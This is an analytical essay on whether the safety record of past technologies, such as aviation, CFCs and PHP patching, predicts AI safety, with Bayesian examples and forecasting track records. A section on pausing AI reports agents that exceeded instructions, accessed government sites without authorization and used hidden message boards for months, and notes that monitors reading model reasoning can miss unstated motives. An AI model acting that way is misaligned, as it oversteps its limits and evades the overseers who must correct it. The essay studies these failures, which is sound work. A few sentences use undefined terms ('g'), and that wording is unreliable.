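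A lesson also has to reach the others who could make the same mistake. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction to approach the airport, and 92 people died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake at the same airport and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential system through which crews could report such near misses so that others could learn from them.

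Even now, correction can come too late for some passengers. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, investigators soon suspected software that pushed the nose down. The US regulator estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software wasn't fixed, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months after the first. The two crashes killed 346 people.

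Flying became safer despite crashes because each one kills at most a few hundred people, nobody can overlook it, and it usually leaves wreckage and recordings. Regulators can also ground every aircraft of the same type. An AI failure might have none of these features.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, came much closer to causing a global catastrophe. Chemists developed them in the late 1920s as safe refrigerants, since they were neither flammable nor toxic to people. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, using a detector he had invented for other purposes. In 1973 he and his colleagues wrote that the compounds posed "no conceivable hazard".

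In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart. The chlorine they released would destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978, but other uses grew.

In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had declined gradually since the mid-1970s and was about 40 percent lower by 1984. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its data-processing software had flagged them as probable errors. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs. They signed about two weeks before scientists announced the aircraft measurements that firmly tied the ozone hole to chlorine. Later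 amendments ended almost all production in rich countries by 1996 and elsewhere by 2010.

The warning came 13 years before the treaty and 36 years before the worldwide phase-out. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so a 2022 United Nations assessment projected that Antarctic ozone would not return to its 1980 level until about 2066. Correction could take this long only because g was even longer. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world in which CFC use had kept growing by 3 percent a year, and that world lost two thirds of its ozone by 2065.

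Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that "mankind has been extremely lucky", because g could easily have been shorter. Atom for atom, bromine destroys far more ozone than chlorine. If industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he said, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the problem.

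Limiting the damage to the ozone layer took both luck and correction. If industry had used bromine instead of the chlorine in CFCs, the same scientists and governments would probably have acted too late. Using chlorine would only have postponed the damage if nobody had acted. It also helped that a few large companies made most of the CFCs and could develop substitutes.

This history is an awkward example for Wildavsky, because the warning came from a calculation made 11 years before anyone reported the ozone hole. If people had waited for visible harm before studying the problem, they would have started much later. The history supports correction as a protective mechanism, but it also supports taking a plausible theory of harm seriously before the harm appears.

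### Pausing and halting AI

AI companies showed in 2026 that they can stop their own work when something goes wrong. OpenAI paused some training in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It paused training of its most capable models on September 20 and resumed on October 1. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that this second pause followed cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. The company also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorized behavior. Holding it back was the kind of easy correction that Collingridge recommended, because nobody outside the company depended on the model yet.

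OpenAI can also stop its models quickly once someone gives the order. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, it said that a central system could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Under the rules that Fortune (2026) described in August, monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious, and staff must pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. If those limits still apply, almost an hour could pass between detection and the order.

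The tools also have to detect the problem, and OpenAI's agents had used unauthorized message boards for about two months before the attack. OpenAI acknowledges that monitors that read a model's written reasoning may miss a motive the reasoning doesn't mention. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that monitoring also requires about a fifth more computing power, which a competitor could save by monitoring less carefully.

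An 11-day pause is modest evidence about what companies would do if correcting a failure were more expensive. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that after the August pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require one. METR later judged the evidence for those safeguards too weak to establish low risk by itself. Each company therefore decides for itself when to stop, and they disagree.

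Halting a model also doesn't change its tendencies. Investigators found the crack in the Comet's fuselage, but developers usually can't identify which part of a model made it misbehave. They can retrain it and check whether the behavior becomes rarer, or restrict what it can access. These measures may work well even if nobody understands the cause, but the Comet was also first modified before anyone knew why it had failed, and another one crashed soon after flights resumed.

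### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Software security is a better test of whether people can fix many faults quickly, because engineers can usually trace a flaw to particular lines of code. About 70 percent of websites whose server language is known use the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers released fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let attackers take over a server.

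The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes a flaw that went unfixed until 2026, although a developer had seen the first signs of it in 2024 while fixing something else. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other software, and the security team could not agree on one, so work stalled repeatedly. On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported the same root cause, and Calif had found a way to exploit it. The team then made the fix its top priority and completed it in 71 days.

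The flaws were supposed to stay secret until the release, but their identification numbers began circulating online in the final days before it. Some attackers already knew about the flaws. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit them to October 17 and reports mass activity soon after the fixes came out. Even so, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged that people had largely averted a wave of mass website hacks.

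The last step was harder to complete. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the update. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that on October 25 researchers saw an attacker, apparently using AI, who had taken over 25 servers, three of them in a network affiliated with the US government. The servers ran PHP 8.0, but the October fixes were for version 8.2 and later. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) makes the general point that a flaw remains dangerous wherever people still run the old software.

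One of the fixes also proved incomplete, and PHP's developers repaired it in November along with other critical flaws (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that reopened the same line of attack. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the October alarm had been an overreaction. The limited damage can't settle that question, because it would be expected after either a false alarm or a prompt response.

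### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

PHP's developers could concentrate on one emergency, but AI is now finding flaws in thousands of places at once. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners use Anthropic's models to search important software for flaws. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than two months before. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) adds that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software.

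Anthropic (2026) gives a higher number of fixes on its own dashboard. The two counts had already disagreed in September, as Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, pointed out. The dashboard's figures for May, which Openwall (2026) preserves, allow a comparison over time:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
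| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of reports patched doubled. Maintainers released about three patches a day over this period. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take almost four years even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Anthropic also warns that a released patch may not be widely installed.

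The backlog is less dangerous than it looks, because many of the reports are unverified. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe security flaws. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws whose discovery it credits to Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that outsiders can't see the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Some large companies have sped up. Anthropic says that Oracle is finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

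Still, AI has so far shortened n much more than f or s. At PHP, AI helps check reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. AI could remove this bottleneck too if maintainers came to trust its patches. Meanwhile, attackers can act within hours. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, set up decoy copies of a medical records system and saw attacks on newly catalogued flaws within a day.

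### Failures that people can and can't correct

The table applies the steps to several kinds of AI failure. "Fix and spread" combines the last two steps.

| Failure | Survive? | Notice? | Trace? | Fix and spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice from a chatbot on its developer's servers | Yes | Usually | Partly | Within days |
| AI-assisted attack through a software flaw | Yes, so far | Often | Yes | Weeks to years |
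| Agents that break rules during training | Yes, so far | Sometimes months late | Partly | Quickly, within one company |
| Dangerous ability in a model with public weights | Depends on the ability | Perhaps only after misuse | Usually | No, old copies remain |
| Release of an engineered pathogen | Perhaps not | After people fall ill | Yes | Perhaps too late |
| Takeover by an AI system | No | Too late | Too late | No |

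Correction works well for a chatbot's bad advice because each error does limited harm and the developer can change the model for everyone. It works less well for software flaws, but society can survive many successful attacks while people install patches.

Even excellent science could be too slow to stop an engineered pathogen. Researchers published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and British regulators authorized the first fully tested vaccine that December. That was extraordinarily fast, yet well over a million people had already died of a disease that killed at most about one in a hundred of those infected. A deadlier virus that spread as easily could do catastrophic damage in eleven months.

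Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second attempt after an AI takeover because no one would survive to correct the failure. Developers can still learn from smaller failures beforehand, as investigators learned from testing a Comet fuselage in a water tank, but an AI system, unlike a fuselage, might behave differently in a test than in actual use.

### The five tests

The cause is easy to identify, since outsiders can see whether investigators explain a crash or a company releases a patch.

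Past safety depended on correcting failures much more for some technologies than for others. Correction saved many airline passengers, but plane crashes could never have killed a large share of humanity. CFCs are much better evidence that correction can prevent global harm, because unchecked use might have damaged farming and health worldwide. But they are a single case, and the ozone layer thinned slowly enough that people had decades to act.

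AI failures are corrected, but unevenly. Companies investigate incidents, pause training and patch software. But no one has the kind of power over AI systems that aviation regulators have to ground every aircraft of a faulty type, and companies can keep a near miss to themselves, as United Airlines did in 1974.

The capacity to correct failures is probably strong enough for frequent, limited failures of models that companies run themselves. The patching backlog is a reason to doubt that it could cope with many serious failures at once. It might also struggle with well-hidden failures, since nobody noticed the agents' message boards for months.

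Correction is weakest on the fifth test because it does not cover every route to catastrophe. It can't help after a failure that nobody can respond to, and a safer version of a published model does not stop anyone from using the old one. In both cases, people would have to correct the mistake before building or releasing the system, when, as Collingridge observed, they know least about the harm it will do.

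## How much a bare count should weigh when the cause is uncertain

Human control, slow diffusion and failures that could be corrected may all have protected people, but nobody knows how much each contributed or how well any of them will work on advanced AI. Someone who can't decide why past technologies were safe can still calculate how much the safety record should change their mind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 technologies have caused no global catastrophe and that three explanations start out equally likely.

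| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of 20 safe technologies | Probability after the record | Risk from advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting cause, which AI shares | 33% | 1 | 47% | 1% |
| A cause that AI lacks | 33% | 1 | 47% | 30% |
| Luck, with a 10% risk each time | 33% | 0.9^20, or about 0.12 | 6% | 10% |

Before anyone looks at the record, the risk from AI is the average of 1, 30 and 10 percent, which is 13.7 percent. Bayes' theorem then multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the record and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The new risk is

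0.47 × 1% + 0.47 × 30% + 0.06 × 10% = 15.2%.

The record of 20 safe technologies slightly raises the estimated risk from AI. It is strong evidence against luck as the explanation for their safety, and luck implied a risk of only 10 percent. The estimate therefore moves toward 15.5 percent, the average risk implied by the other two explanations, since the record doesn't favor one of them over the other. Another 20 safe technologies would raise the estimate to about 15.5 percent.

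Evidence about the cause would matter much more. Suppose investigators learned that people had repeatedly stopped capable AI agents that were trying to avoid being stopped. If this evidence were four times as likely under the lasting cause as under either other explanation, the risk would fall from 15.2 to 6.9 percent.

### Starting values that make the count reassuring

The same record can be reassuring with a different starting point. The last two columns give the risk from AI before and after taking 20 safe technologies into account.

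| Lasting cause | Cause that AI lacks | Luck | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% (1-in-10 risk each time) | 4.8% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% (1-in-10 risk each time) | 25.1% | 26.6% |
| 18% | 2% | 80% (1-in-10 risk each time) | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| 18% | 2% | 80% (3-in-10 risk each time) | 24.8% | 4.0% |

The record most reassures people who started out thinking that every new technology carried a high risk. In the last row, it cuts the estimated risk by five sixths. People who already believed that past safety had a lasting cause learn almost nothing from the record, although they may cite it as their main evidence.

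Even an endless record has a limited effect. If someone considers the lasting cause r times as likely as the cause that AI lacks, then as the record grows, the risk approaches

(r × 1% + 30%) / (r + 1).

When r is 9, as in the last two rows, the limit is 3.9 percent. For the limit to fall below 2 percent, r must be more than 28. We can't get this ratio from the count, so it has to come from evidence about what protected people in the past and whether the same protection applies to AI.

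### Why forecasters distrust causal stories

A defender of counting can reply that nobody should trust their own estimate of r, because a clever person can invent a causal story for almost any conclusion. If one of the 20 technologies had caused a catastrophe, people would surely have explained afterward why it was inevitable.

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a 1993 article by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, gives the example of a team in Israel, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. All the members, including the team's curriculum expert, estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated this team slightly below average. The team took eight years to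 finish.

Kahneman and Lovallo called the first kind of estimate the inside view, in which people think through their plan and the obstacles they foresee. In the outside view, they ignore most of the details and look at how similar cases turned out. The curriculum expert had all the information he needed for an outside view but did not use it until someone asked.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, has collected much more systematic evidence. In 2002 he and two colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Nine in ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads, and estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years.

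In 2004, British transport officials adopted a remedy based on this work. A planner who wanted an 80 percent chance of keeping a rail project within budget had to add 57 percent to the basic estimate. For Edinburgh's new tram line, this raised the figure from the promoters' £320 million to £400 million. The line eventually cost £776 million, about £630 million in 2004 prices. The outside view had improved the estimate, but it was still far too low.

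Planners can use this method because they have dozens of past rail projects, built by similar organizations, with overruns of many sizes. They can see how often costs rose by half, and later check whether the adjusted budgets did better. The safety record has fewer and less similar cases, with no catastrophes among them. Lovallo and Kahneman themselves warned in a 2003 article that the outside view may miss extreme outcomes with no precedent.

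An AI company's safety plan is also an inside view, and Flyvbjerg's data on past projects suggest that people who plan from an inside view are usually too optimistic. The existence of a plan is therefore weak evidence that AI will be safe.

### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters have applied both enumerative and mechanism-based induction to AI. From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The organizers' summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the chance of human extinction at 6 percent. The median superforecaster said 9 percent and 1 percent.

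The two groups disagreed most about AI. One commenter on the announcement thought they mainly disagreed about whether to take an inside or an outside view. If so, people who tend to start from base rates were less worried. The organizers had paid participants to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

The experts were not a representative sample. About 42 percent of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that a general outlook on danger explains part of the disagreement.

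The answer format may matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, people who gave the risk of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, estimated it to be about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. An employee of the institute guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less sensitive to the format, but nobody had tested this. A 1 percent estimate isn't very informative if the same forecaster might have said one in 50,000 when asked for odds.

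By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. Across this question and three on language-model benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

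The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Experts seem to have been more optimistic about technology in general, which helped them on AI and hurt them here. Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

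Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, that nothing would change and that current trends would continue. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. This is good evidence for simple rules on questions of that kind, but not on global catastrophe, where the no-change rule would be right every year until a catastrophe happened.

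Trusting simple rules doesn't always lead to reassuring conclusions about AI. Extrapolating from the safety record of past technologies suggests that advanced AI will be safe, while extrapolating from recent trends in AI's abilities suggests that it will arrive soon. Neither extrapolation shows what will happen after it arrives.

### Forecasters change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) compares their answers from April and May with those from the summer of 2025. In 2025, the most common view among superforecasters was that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. By 2026, their most common view was that it would be the technology of the century, like electricity. Experts'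 views moved in the same direction, but less.

The panel also predicted when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence existed, defined as AI that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance of this before 2100 at 80 percent. If it happens, experts expected it around 2050 and superforecasters around 2047.

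One of the panel's short-run forecasts looked too cautious before the survey had closed. Experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take people about three and a half hours. On May 8, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes. The superforecasters' shift over the year shows that people who rely on base rates respond to evidence about AI, but also that their earlier estimates were a poor guide to how fast AI would improve.

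### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Others can check both predictions, which rest on the causal claim that these tasks involve so much randomness that people already perform close to the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor said they were unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration or limited patience.

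AI has since almost caught up with the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the leading systems' results on its benchmark looked more like a tie with superforecasters than a win. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes even the tie in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the institute compared new AI systems with human forecasts from a single round in 2024. The company has an interest in the result, but its objection is reasonable, and the institute planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall.

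A contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says the two are now close.

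Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, but only narrowly. If AI stays level with the best people for several years, that would support their claim that both are near the limit. If it keeps improving as it did in 2025, the limit is higher than they thought. The gap on Metaculus hardly changed between spring and summer 2026, but that period is too short to show which is happening.

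Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion is harder to judge. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) found that a model with some personal information about its opponents often changed their opinions more than human debaters did. But the participants gave up nothing by changing their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor had already complained that tests of AI persuasion either involved no sacrifice or asked people to give up a £20 bonus to charity. A fair test would require trying to persuade people to do themselves real harm, which researchers can't ethically do.

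### The moving dates of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) also based its forecasts on a causal claim, that AI would speed up its own development. Many readers took the title as a firm prediction. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been the single most likely year, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

Those dates have moved a great deal. The table draws on the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It gives the dates by which two of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, each thought AI had a 50 percent chance of matching top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

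| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in its scenario, although most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the figure to between 70 and 90 percent. The update conceded that China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and that the scenario had greatly overestimated how many Americans would tell pollsters that technology was the country's most important problem.

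Their next surprise was in the opposite direction. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) to calculate in November that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which would put events five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large at less than 4 percent. All of them now expect that in 2027 an AI company will be able to replace its human researchers with AI, unless someone deliberately slows development.

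METR's estimate is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the estimate is roughly right, the forecast's general account of AI speeding up AI research has done well, but its model of the timing has done badly. Revising a forecast when evidence arrives is usually a virtue, but a causal model whose dates move by years within months is a weak basis for confidence in any particular year.

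### What short-run accuracy shows about catastrophe

People's accuracy on other questions has so far not helped show whose catastrophe forecasts to trust. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a similar result for dates. Among 421 people who made forecasts about 2025, those who expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later.

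People who disagree about catastrophe often agree about the next few years. In a joint Asterisk article, the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams wrote that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. High scores therefore won't settle their dispute, which is about what such scores mean for real work. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, think they mean much less than the *AI 2027* team does.

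Skill at predicting benchmark scores also may not carry over to predicting global catastrophes, because forecasters can develop that skill by making many predictions and learning from their errors, and nobody gets that practice with global catastrophes.

Waiting to see whether the catastrophe forecasts themselves come true doesn't help much either. Suppose the risk in each of the tournament's estimates is spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. The superforecasters' 9 percent is then about 0.12 percent a year, and the experts' 20 percent is about 0.29 percent. Four years without a catastrophe had a 99.5 percent chance if the superforecasters were right and a 98.9 percent chance if the experts were. Someone who initially found the two estimates equally credible should now favor the superforecasters by 50.2 to 49.8. If there is still no catastrophe by 2050, the odds will be 51.2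 to 48.8.

The quiet years are even weaker evidence if most of the risk comes after someone builds advanced AI, because both groups would then expect the years before it to be quiet. Short-run forecasts about the causes of safety would be more useful. For example, people could predict how often AI agents will evade their monitors over the next year, or how long companies will take to notice. The two sides in Asterisk are looking for measures that would distinguish their views early, and forecasts like these could do that even if no catastrophe occurs.
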